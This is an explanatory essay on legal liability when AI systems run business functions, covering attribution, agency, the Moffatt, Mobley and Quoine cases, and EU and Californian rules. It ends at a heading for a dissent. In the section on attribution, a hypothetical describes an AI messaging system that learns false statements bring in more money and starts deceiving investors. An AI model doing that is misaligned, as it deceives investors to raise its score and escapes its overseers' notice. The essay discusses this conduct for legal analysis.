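# Liability and control when business functions are run by AI systems

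## How companies act, and who answers for them

When a company's software causes a loss, courts decide who must pay by applying rules made for people and organisations. These rules come from company law, agency law (which covers people who act on behalf of others) and tort law (which covers civil wrongs such as negligence). Businesses now give a growing share of their work to AI agents, which are software systems that pursue a goal by taking actions without a human approving each one. These agents answer customers, screen job applicants, place trades and, in a few experiments, manage shops.

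Nobody can sue an AI agent, because it is not a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A company is a legal person, separate from the people who own and run it. Anyone harmed by an AI system therefore has to find a person or company to answer for it. *AI and the Law* (2025), from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, warned of "liability gaps", harms for which no such person or company exists. It added that many harms already go uncompensated, so a gap calls for reform only where the result is unsatisfactory. The Commission also raised the option of making AI systems legal persons, but thought it unclear whether any existing system was advanced enough, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*.

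### Whose acts and knowledge count as the company's

A company has no body or mind, so a court can ascribe to it only what others did or thought. Rules of attribution decide whose acts, knowledge and intentions count as the company's. In *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand that English courts still follow, Lord Hoffmann set out the order in which courts apply these rules. They look first to the company's constitution and company statutes, under which a board vote, for example, is a decision of the company. They then apply the ordinary rules of agency and employment. If neither set of rules settles the matter, the court asks whose act or knowledge the legislators meant to count for the particular statute. In *Meridian*, an investment manager had bought a large stake in another company for his employer without the board's knowledge. The court held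 that the employer knew of the stake because the manager did, and so had broken its duty to disclose it.

All of this assumes that some human knows about the wrongdoing. The Law Commission considered a case in which no human does. A company lets an AI system write and send all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements bring in more money and starts to make them, and no employee reads the messages. Knowingly or recklessly making such statements is a crime under section 89 of the UK's Financial Services Act 2012. The system cannot commit the crime because it is not a person. The company did not know of the statements, because no human whose knowledge counts as the company's knew of them. To prove that the company was reckless, a prosecutor must show that it was aware of a risk of false statements and unreasonably took that risk. The Commission thought this might be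 hard to prove. It may be, but AI systems are well known for producing confident falsehoods, and a company that deployed one in 2026 would struggle to deny that it was aware of any risk. The dispute would more likely be about whether taking the risk was reasonable, given how the company had tested the system.

The example also assumes that the company "made" the statements. Acts are usually easier to attribute to a company than knowledge is, and most of the rules for attributing acts come from agency law.

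### Agents, employees and the limits of their authority

A legal agent acts on behalf of a principal, and the agent's acts bind the principal when they fall within the agent's authority. The standard American account is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It does not bind courts, but they rely on it heavily. Under its definition, agency arises when one person agrees to have another act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so.

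An agent has implied authority to do what they could reasonably believe the principal wanted, even if the principal never said so. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a manager who hands an assistant a document at three in the afternoon, says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone without saying how to send it. The assistant uses a $150 courier, although others charged $100 and $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to do so, given the urgency and the lack of instructions.

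A company can also be bound by someone it never authorised, if its own conduct led an outsider reasonably to believe that it had. This is called apparent authority. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes one case in which a claim of apparent authority failed and one in which it succeeded. In *CSX Transportation v Recovery Express* (2006), a man used an email address at Recovery Express's domain to buy scrap railcars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost, because the court reasoned that an email address shows some connection with a company but not the power to buy railcars for it. In *Kidd v Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), Edison's company had told its agent to hire singers only on terms that tied their pay to each recital's takings. The agent hired them on the unconditional terms usual in the music business, and the company had to honour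 those terms because the singers had no reason to suspect a secret restriction.

An employer must pay for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them well and did nothing wrong itself. This rule, called vicarious liability, does not apply when the employee is on a "frolic", the courts' term for a course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer's.

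### Why software counts as a tool

American and English lawyers have mostly refused to treat an AI agent as an employee or legal agent of the company that uses it. DeMott, the Restatement's principal drafter, explains that both principal and agent must be persons, able to hold rights and owe obligations. Exceptions are possible, since maritime law lets claimants proceed against a ship, but a ship still cannot appoint its own lawyer. DeMott considers a computer program an instrumentality of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. Desai and Riedl add that software cannot consent to a relationship, and that agency law disciplines agents with penalties such as lost pay and personal liability, which have no effect on a program.

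An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that the employee was on a "frolic", acting for personal purposes outside the job. DeMott argues that the user of a program has no such defense, even when the program malfunctions in ways that neither its designer nor its user anticipated. She was writing about programs that traded within limits fixed in their code, whereas today's systems can generate an open-ended range of actions. Her argument still applies to them because it depends on software's legal status, not its predictability.

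The most prominent recent application came from the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit on 4 August 2026. The AI company Perplexity offers a browser with an assistant that shops on Amazon when its user asks. Amazon sued under the federal anti-hacking statute and won an order stopping the assistant. The appeals court lifted the order, holding that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user, not Perplexity, was entering Amazon's computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges confined the holding to computer access and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does.

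So calling software a tool does not settle whose tool it is. The judges relied on the assistant running on the user's own machine. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, objects that AI agents increasingly run on their providers' servers, and proposes asking whom the software was acting for. The answer would be the user, unless the provider was using the session for its own purposes. That seems the better test, since who wanted the shopping done does not depend on which computer runs the program. No court has yet adopted it for AI agents.

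In tort, the tool view can work in the company's favour. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led panel of lawyers, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. Its reasoning, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), is that vicarious liability means answering for a wrong committed by another legal person. An AI system is not a legal person and commits no wrongs, so the company cannot be vicariously liable for what it does. If a warehouse company's forklift driver carelessly injures a visiting courier, the company pays, however careful its managers were. If software was driving the forklift, the courier has to show that the company itself was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the software, or that someone else, such as the developer, was careless. A company that replaces a worker with software may therefore become harder to sue for the same accident.

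There are exceptions. The company still answers for an employee who misuses the software. Some duties also stay with the company whoever or whatever does the work, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. The Taskforce thought an organisation with such a duty would probably be liable for harm done by AI even if it had not been negligent in using it.

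### What a creditor can collect

Even after a company is found liable, whether anyone gets paid depends on what the company owns and which legal form its founders chose.

A general partnership is two or more persons carrying on a business for profit as co-owners, each liable for all its debts. It requires no paperwork, and people can form one without realising it. A corporation's shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the managers. A limited liability company (LLC) is an American form whose owners, called members, can set almost all its internal rules in a contract called the operating agreement. The owners of corporations and LLCs have limited liability, which means they do not pay the company's debts beyond what they put in.

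Suppose Ana and Ben each put $50,000 into a business selling refurbished laptops. Their purchasing software orders $500,000 of stock that turns out to be worthless, through no fault of the supplier, and the contract binds the business. The business has $100,000 in the bank. Ana has $600,000 of her own and Ben has $20,000.

If the business is a general partnership, the supplier takes the $100,000 and can then collect the other $400,000 from the owners. Each owner owes the full amount, so the supplier can collect all of it from Ana, who would then have to recover Ben's share from him. If the business is a corporation or an LLC, the supplier collects $100,000 and loses $400,000. Ana and Ben each lose their $50,000 and keep the rest of their money.

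Now suppose that Ana had been paying her mortgage from the LLC's account and, when the invoice arrived, moved $80,000 of its cash to herself, leaving it with $20,000. The supplier can ask a court to pierce the veil, which means making owners pay a company's debts because they abused the company form. Courts do not do this merely because a company cannot pay. Judges look for signs such as owners mixing their money with the company's or running it with far too little capital for its risks, and they usually want some fraud or injustice as well. If the supplier succeeds, Ana owes the remaining $480,000. Ben would probably keep his protection if he had no part in the abuse.

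Limited liability protects people only as owners, so they remain liable for their own wrongs. If Ana had carelessly set up software that injured someone, the victim could sue her personally despite the LLC. Limited liability also affects some creditors more than others. A supplier who doubts that a small company will pay can demand a personal guarantee from Ana before shipping, but a stranger injured by the company's software has no chance to ask for one beforehand.

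### Formal control and practical control

Formal control is the power to decide that company law assigns. Shareholders vote, directors manage, and the members of an LLC do whatever their operating agreement provides. Practical control means making the company's decisions in fact, whoever holds the formal power. Different people sometimes held the two long before AI, for instance where a founder's relatives sat on the board and signed whatever the founder put in front of them. English law calls such a founder a shadow director, but the definition covers only a "person" whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow.

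Burri, in *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence*, foresaw the same split with software. Systems might prove so useful that managers grew complacent and left them "de facto in charge of companies", and the programmers might then be the only humans with real influence over what the companies did. He and his co-authors also described a more deliberate route, in which an operating agreement adopts a system's actions as the company's own. The LLC suits this better than the corporation. *Distributed Ledgers, Artificial Intelligence and the Purpose of the Corporation* (Bruner, 2020) notes that Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every corporate director to be a human being. The LLC's flexibility, by contrast, could allow management by algorithm. Some scholars go further and argue for LLCs with no members.

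How far practical control has passed to software is a matter of degree, and a ladder of four steps is enough to place the cases:

1. Software advises, and a human decides.
2. Software performs one function, such as answering customers or setting prices, without a human approving each act.
3. Software makes all the daily decisions of a business, under a human who can override it.
4. Software runs the business, and no human has the power to override it.

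When software only advises, the human's own judgement still affects liability. In the Taskforce's example, a court would probably reduce the damages of a driver who followed an AI-planned route despite knowing of serious hazards on it. When a business delegates a single function to AI, it usually pays for mistakes, sometimes without contesting liability. Desai and Riedl cite an entrepreneur who used AI tools for the sales site, advertisements and customer service of a company that the *New York Times* put at $1.8 billion. When the software quoted customers the wrong prices, he honoured them.

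At the higher steps, responsibility may move towards the system's developer. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's statement that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely English courts are to hold its developer liable for harm it does while operating autonomously. The largest legal change is between the third step and the fourth. A human who can override the software but never does has lost practical control but kept formal control, and a claimant can at least ask why the human failed to step in. Once nobody can override the software, the claimant loses that argument. Agency law would not help even if software were a person, because a principal must be able to assess, instruct and dismiss the agent throughout the relationship. The comparison with a typewriter is weaker too, because a typewriter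 stops when the typist does. A court could still hold whoever started the software responsible, but would have to decide for how long.

Three questions apply at every step: who or what was in control, formally and in practice; who bore the loss; and whether existing company law allowed the arrangement. The party that bore the loss may not be the one that was liable. Ana and Ben's LLC owed the supplier $500,000, but the supplier bore most of that loss itself. On the third question, legislators may never have considered the arrangement. Burri observed that company law had "little or nothing to say about programmers or autonomous systems".

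## Chatbots and hiring software: Moffatt v Air Canada and Mobley v Workday

Businesses most commonly use AI for a single function, such as answering customers or sorting job applications. Two disputes show how existing law treats mistakes in such work. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay for wrong information from its chatbot. In *Mobley v Workday*, which has not yet reached trial, job applicants are suing the company that supplied the screening software instead of the employers that rejected them.

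### What the chatbot told Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for passengers travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline accepted no claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly out and C$845.38 to fly back, and applied for the discount on 17 November. An airline employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada would not refund the difference.

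Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Later accounts often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it comes from Rivers's summary. The airline's actual argument would have failed for human staff too, since a company is generally responsible for what its employees tell customers. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

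Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements: a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, and the chatbot's statement was wrong. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline replied that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but did not explain why customers should trust one page over another or check them against each other. For the same reason, Moffatt's reliance was reasonable. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute knowing the full fare applied.

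The finding of negligence rests on little evidence. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers had no record of testing or error rates. Since a company is liable in negligence only for its own carelessness, a defendant that produced such records might win. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never supplied them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a company can use its terms to disclaim its chatbot's statements. The decision does not bind other courts, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow legal scholars that it was a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis.

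Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. The damages were meant to be the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare, which an airline employee had put at about $380 each way before taxes. (By the tribunal's own figures the difference is $670.88. Two slips in addition cost Moffatt $20.)

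### A vendor as its customers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs across many industries. The employers all used Workday's software to collect and screen applications. Mobley began applying in 2017 and says he was rejected every time. One of the jobs had much the same requirements as the work he was already doing for that employer as a contractor. For another, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later, which suggests that no human read his application.

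Mobley sued Workday under the federal statutes against race, age and disability discrimination at work. These statutes mainly regulate employers, which was a problem for his case because Workday was not the one hiring. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of the amended complaint to proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

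The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a third party is an agent in this sense if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. The agent here is Workday the company, and its software is still a tool, so the ruling is consistent with the usual view that software cannot be anyone's agent. Agency law mostly makes principals answer for their agents, but under Lin's reading the agent is itself liable as an employer. Workday objected that the word "agent" was there only to make employers liable. Lin answered that Workday had raised the point too late and that the text was against it.

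Her test also puts less weight on the principal's control than ordinary agency law does. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers did not tightly control its tools, and Lin treated this as a reason to make Workday liable as well as them. At the hearing, she had asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers who did not know about the screening would not be liable for intentional discrimination, which would leave nobody liable for it unless the vendor could be.

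Lin limited the theory to software that takes part in deciding whom to hire. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort people by date of birth and discard everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent. Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. His surviving claims, which require no proof of intent, are for disparate impact, meaning that a practice neutral on its face harms a protected group much more than others.

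Lin was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that the facts Mobley alleged were true and decide only whether they made a plausible claim. She has not found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or that it rejected Mobley.

### The case at the end of 2026

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join his age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) limits the collective to people aged forty or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically. The collective excludes applicants whom the software filtered using only the employer's own criteria, because Workday would then be in the same position as the spreadsheet maker.

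This too was a preliminary step, and Mobley had to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Its only legal effect is that potential members receive notice and can opt in. Workday objected that hundreds of millions of people might be eligible, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

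In March 2026, Lin confirmed that the federal age statute protects job applicants as well as employees, as HR Dive reported. In June she also allowed claims under California's discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In May, a magistrate judge refused the applicants' request for the data from Workday's own bias tests, a ruling that may matter more at trial. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, the judge held that lawyer-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The applicants must therefore look for statistical evidence elsewhere.

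On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the applicants' request for a wider class action over race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says its customers choose which features to switch on and their recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined, and that these people report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not.

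That last comparison proves little, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Comparing rejection rates would be more useful. Workday also says that the applicants' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, which the available data do not include. If that is right, it is a more serious problem for the applicants, because a disparate impact claim needs evidence on both. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

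The dispute is partly about how much practical control employers handed over. Workday says its software only advises recruiters, while the applicants say it does the screening itself. Both could be right about different customers, because each customer configures the tools for itself. Workday might then be one employer's legal agent but only a software supplier to another, like a spreadsheet maker. That would make it harder to try 15,000 claims together.

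### Who can be sued

A person harmed by a company's software may have a claim against the business that used it, the vendor that supplied it, or the developer that built the model inside it. Suppose a hotel runs its heating with an AI agent that a vendor built on another company's general-purpose model. One night the agent raises the hot-water temperature to save energy later, and the water scalds a guest.

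The guest could most easily sue the hotel, which owed its guests reasonable care and chose to let software control the boiler. Hiring a vendor does not end that responsibility. In *Mobley*, Lin likewise noted that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring, so the agency theory adds a defendant without releasing the employers. The applicants sued Workday because it connected hundreds of separate rejections, each of which would be hard to prove discriminatory and perhaps not worth a lawsuit.

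The vendor would be liable to the guest if it had been careless, for instance by never testing whether the AI agent kept the water at a safe temperature. In discrimination cases, the vendor may also be liable as its customer's agent. California's highest court held in 2023 that a business acting as an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in the discrimination. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that Lin relied on that ruling in June 2026 to reject Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability.

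The developer is the furthest from the guest, who would have to trace the scalding to a flaw in the general-purpose model. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, compare AI companies to the firms that make the parts of a consumer product. One company trains a model, another adapts it and a third offers it to users, and the duty of each depends on what it contributed. If the agent had only overcharged the guest, a claim against the vendor or developer would be much harder, because courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss when the parties had no dealings with each other.

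The companies can divide the final cost among themselves by contract. The hotel might require the vendor to reimburse it, or the vendor might cap what it owes the hotel. Such terms do not normally bind the guest.

### Europe's product liability rules

In the European Union, a guest injured in this way will soon have an easier claim against the companies that made the software. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability is strict, so a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

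A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. When courts apply this test to AI, they must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after sale. They can also order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A maker remains liable for defects caused by its later updates. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control becomes liable as a manufacturer, which could include a vendor that retrains someone else's model.

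Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. It does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, or damage to the defective product itself. Purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not create liability under it either, so it would have helped neither Moffatt nor Mobley. Even where a chatbot's wrong answer leads to a physical injury, liability is uncertain because, according to the directive's preamble, information is not a product.

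In September 2022 the European Commission proposed another law that might have covered some of these losses, the AI Liability Directive. It dealt with claims in which the claimant has to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, which include hiring software, and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that year. A European applicant in Mobley's position can still use equality law, which shifts the burden of proof once there are facts suggesting discrimination. But those rules mainly target employers, and a claim against the vendor would depend largely on national law.

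### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has instead restricted what defendants can argue. Its statute AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). This wording covers the hotel, the vendor and the developer.

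Few defendants had tried this argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), knew of none that had succeeded, and gave Air Canada as an example of one that had tried. The statute does not change the burden of proof, so a claimant must still prove every element of the claim. Its main practical effect is to stop defendants from spending years testing the argument in court.

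Business groups feared that judges might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments in September 2025 made clear that defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. They can also point to the fault of others, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws. Under the bill, the hotel could not defend itself by saying that the agent raised the temperature on its own, but it could argue that a plumber had removed the safety valve, that the vendor had sent out a faulty update, or that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

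The last of these arguments, that nobody could have predicted what the system would do, could bring back the banned defence in another form. It is close to "the system did it by itself", and it sounds more plausible the more freedom a system has. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that excusing a developer because the path to the harm was novel, complex or obscure misallocates responsibility. Negligence law already partly supports this view, since courts generally require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. The hotel did not need to predict the agent's reasoning to know that a system controlling a boiler might scald someone. The defence would be stronger for a general-purpose model, whose developer cannot list everything customers will connect it to.

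Other states may go further for some claims. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### Judging AI by objective standards

Wrongs that require a state of mind remain a problem under both AB 316 and the negligence rules. Lin dismissed Mobley's intentional discrimination claims because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate, and the Law Commission's example of an AI system that lies to investors raised a similar difficulty. Ayres and Balkin argue that if liability depends on intention, companies could gain immunity by using software that has no intentions.

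They argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with software, and they propose two remedies adapted from methods courts already use for people. The first is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, an idea that also appears in Delaware's draft bill for AI-managed companies. The second is to hold the people and companies behind the program to an objective standard of conduct. Where the law would require proof that a human acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, a claimant would only have to show that the company designed, maintained or used the program unreasonably. Where human workers already face a stricter standard, such as a trustee's high duty to a beneficiary, the company would have to meet that standard too.

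In the Law Commission's example, a court would then decide whether the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent false statements to investors, such as testing the system and checking samples of its messages. It would not need to find an employee who knew that the messages were false.

One objection is that this treats carelessness as dishonesty. The law requires proof of intention for serious wrongs partly because they carry heavier penalties and more blame. Ayres and Balkin reply that such requirements mainly protect human freedom. American law makes it hard for public figures to win libel cases, for example, because people who feared being sued over honest mistakes might stop speaking. A program has no such freedom to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. This reply is good where the remedy is compensation, but weaker for criminal penalties, which would fall on a company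 and its owners, not on the program. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a more selective approach, in which courts weigh a set of factors to decide when AI conduct counts as intentional for a particular legal rule.

The proposal also assumes that there is always someone to hold to the standard. Ayres and Balkin write that human beings are "always the real parties in interest". The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan disagrees, arguing in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in the position of responsibility. The claimants in *Moffatt* and *Mobley* did not face this problem because they knew which company's software they were dealing with. But when software runs a business that nobody admits to owning or managing, an objective standard cannot help a claimant who has no defendant.

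## Trading programs that make contracts: Quoine v B2C2

In financial markets, programs often make contracts with other programs, whereas Moffatt and Mobley were people dealing with a company's software. The people who owe the money learn of the contract afterwards. In the leading judgment on such contracts, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held by four to one that a cryptocurrency exchange had no right to cancel trades made at about 250 times the market price. The court's reasoning depended on what one programmer had known, which makes it hard to apply to software that learns.

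### A missed password change

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore on which customers traded currencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market maker, a trader that constantly offers both to buy and to sell so that others can always find someone to deal with. Quoine's Quoter program collected prices from other exchanges and posted orders based on them. B2C2, an English company, was a smaller market maker active on 15 exchanges. Its software traded around the clock, but its two founders watched the trades only during business hours.

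On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords on several systems and forgot to update the Quoter program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped posting orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody noticed, because the alert for such failures was switched off. Over the next six days, other traders used up the orders that remained.

Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a trader named Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software constantly checked whether they could repay, based on the cost of buying ether from the available sell orders. By late on 19 April, so few sell orders remained that the software treated both borrowers as at risk of default. At 11.31 pm it began buying ether on Pulsar's behalf at the best available price, however high. It paid 0.03949 bitcoin per ether at first, then 0.04233 for the last of Quoine's old orders, then between 0.05 and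 1 bitcoin to other traders. At 11.52 pm B2C2's software offered ether at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin. These were now the cheapest offers left, and the exchange accepted them.

B2C2's software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It would have stopped working if there were no orders, so Maxime Boonen, the founder who wrote nearly all of it, had given it a fallback price. He first set this price close to infinity, later at about 50 bitcoin per ether, and from June 2016 at 10. He wanted a price that exchanges would not reject and that B2C2 "would not regret" if someone accepted it.

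An ordinary sale from the same night shows how much difference this made. According to the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2017), an early ruling in the case, B2C2 sold 46.8384 ether at 11.29 pm for 0.03969496 bitcoin each. That came to 1.86 bitcoin, or about $2,200 at the $1,200 per bitcoin that B2C2's software used as a benchmark. At 10 bitcoin each, the same amount of ether would have brought in 468.38 bitcoin, or about $562,000. In total, the disputed trades gave B2C2 3,092.5 bitcoin for 309.25 ether, which would have been worth about 12.4 bitcoin at the usual rate. (The trial judge counted seven trades and the appeal judges 13, probably because the exchange filled some of B2C2's seven orders in parts. The totals are the same.)

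Pulsar had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account. The exchange's software did not check whether customers could pay, so it debited Pulsar more than 3,000 bitcoin and credited B2C2 with coins Pulsar did not have. At 6.15 the next morning, B2C2 sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, but B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible".

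### How two programs make a contract

A contract normally requires one party to make an offer and another to accept it. Here no human made, read or accepted an offer, and nobody knew about the trades until they were over. The Singapore Court of Appeal did not think this prevented a contract. It relied partly on an English case about a car park, in which Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money. In another English case, insurers had to honour policies that brokers' software issued automatically, even if the insurers did not yet know about them. B2C2 and the two borrowers had likewise chosen to trade through programs. The contracts were between B2C2 and the borrowers, and Quoine only provided the platform.

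In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Quoine asked the trial court, the Singapore International Commercial Court, to treat the trading programs as their users' legal agents, as some scholars had proposed. Judge Simon Thorley declined to decide that question. He said the programs "have no mind of their own" and compared them to a kitchen blender.

American law reaches the same result by statute. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. Under section 14, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, much as the Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's shopping assistant, so it is not an agent in the legal sense. The drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience and change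 their own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the definition to account for those abilities.

Section 14 settles whether a contract can exist, but not whether a party can get out of it. Section 10 lets a human undo some errors made when dealing with a program that gave no chance to correct them. When both sides are programs, it helps only if the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, so the ordinary law of mistake usually applies.

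### Why the programmer's knowledge mattered

Quoine first argued that its own terms let it cancel the trades. A risk statement it had posted in March 2017 said it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". But Quoine had put the statement under a separate link without telling users that their contract had changed, so the clause did not bind B2C2. Quoine's remaining defence was unilateral mistake, which applies when only one party is mistaken. Strictly, the mistake was Pulsar's and Tomita's, but the court assumed that Quoine could rely on it.

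People must usually keep to what they appear to have agreed, even if they made a mistake, because otherwise nobody could rely on a contract. This rule does not apply when the other party knows about the mistake. In an earlier Singapore case, an employee of an online shop accidentally changed the price of a printer from $3,854 to $66, and by morning 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Some of the buyers sued for delivery and lost, because they had known the price was wrong. A buyer who honestly believed the printers were in a clearance sale would have had a much better claim.

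Singapore recognises two versions of this defence. At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about an important term and the other knew of the mistake or deliberately ignored the obvious. Under equity, a more flexible set of rules, a court can set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake, provided that party also behaved unconscionably.

The majority first held that there had been no mistake about a term of the contract. The exchange's software had placed orders to buy at the best available price, and it had bought at that price. Pulsar and Tomita's mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. In an 1871 English case about a sale of oats, the judges had said that a buyer who wrongly assumes the oats are old must still pay if the contract does not promise old oats, even if the seller notices the error and says nothing.

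In case they were wrong about that, the judges also asked whether B2C2 had known of the mistake. B2C2's program could only do what Boonen had programmed it to do, so they looked at his knowledge. They considered everything he knew from writing the program until the trades took place. Otherwise a programmer could discover an error later, leave the program running to profit from it, and still claim to have been innocent when writing the code. The judges asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that nobody would accept such an offer except by mistake, and whether he was trying to profit from that. He did not need to have foreseen this particular failure.

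Boonen had thought a trade at the fallback price unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. He would have realised that someone's error was one possible cause, but not that it was the only one. He also did not know that orders were running out that week. Thorley called his programming "opportunistic" but not sinister, and the majority agreed.

This test is very hard to satisfy, because a programmer who believes that an extraordinary price might have even a remote honest explanation does not have the necessary knowledge. It also favours programmers who think less about how such prices could arise. If Boonen had listed all the ways an exchange could run out of orders and concluded that each involved a malfunction, B2C2 would have had a weaker case. Asking instead what he should have known might have corrected this, but Thorley applied that test by imagining a reasonable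 person with Boonen's own reasons and motives, which made a different answer unlikely.

### Lord Mance's dissent

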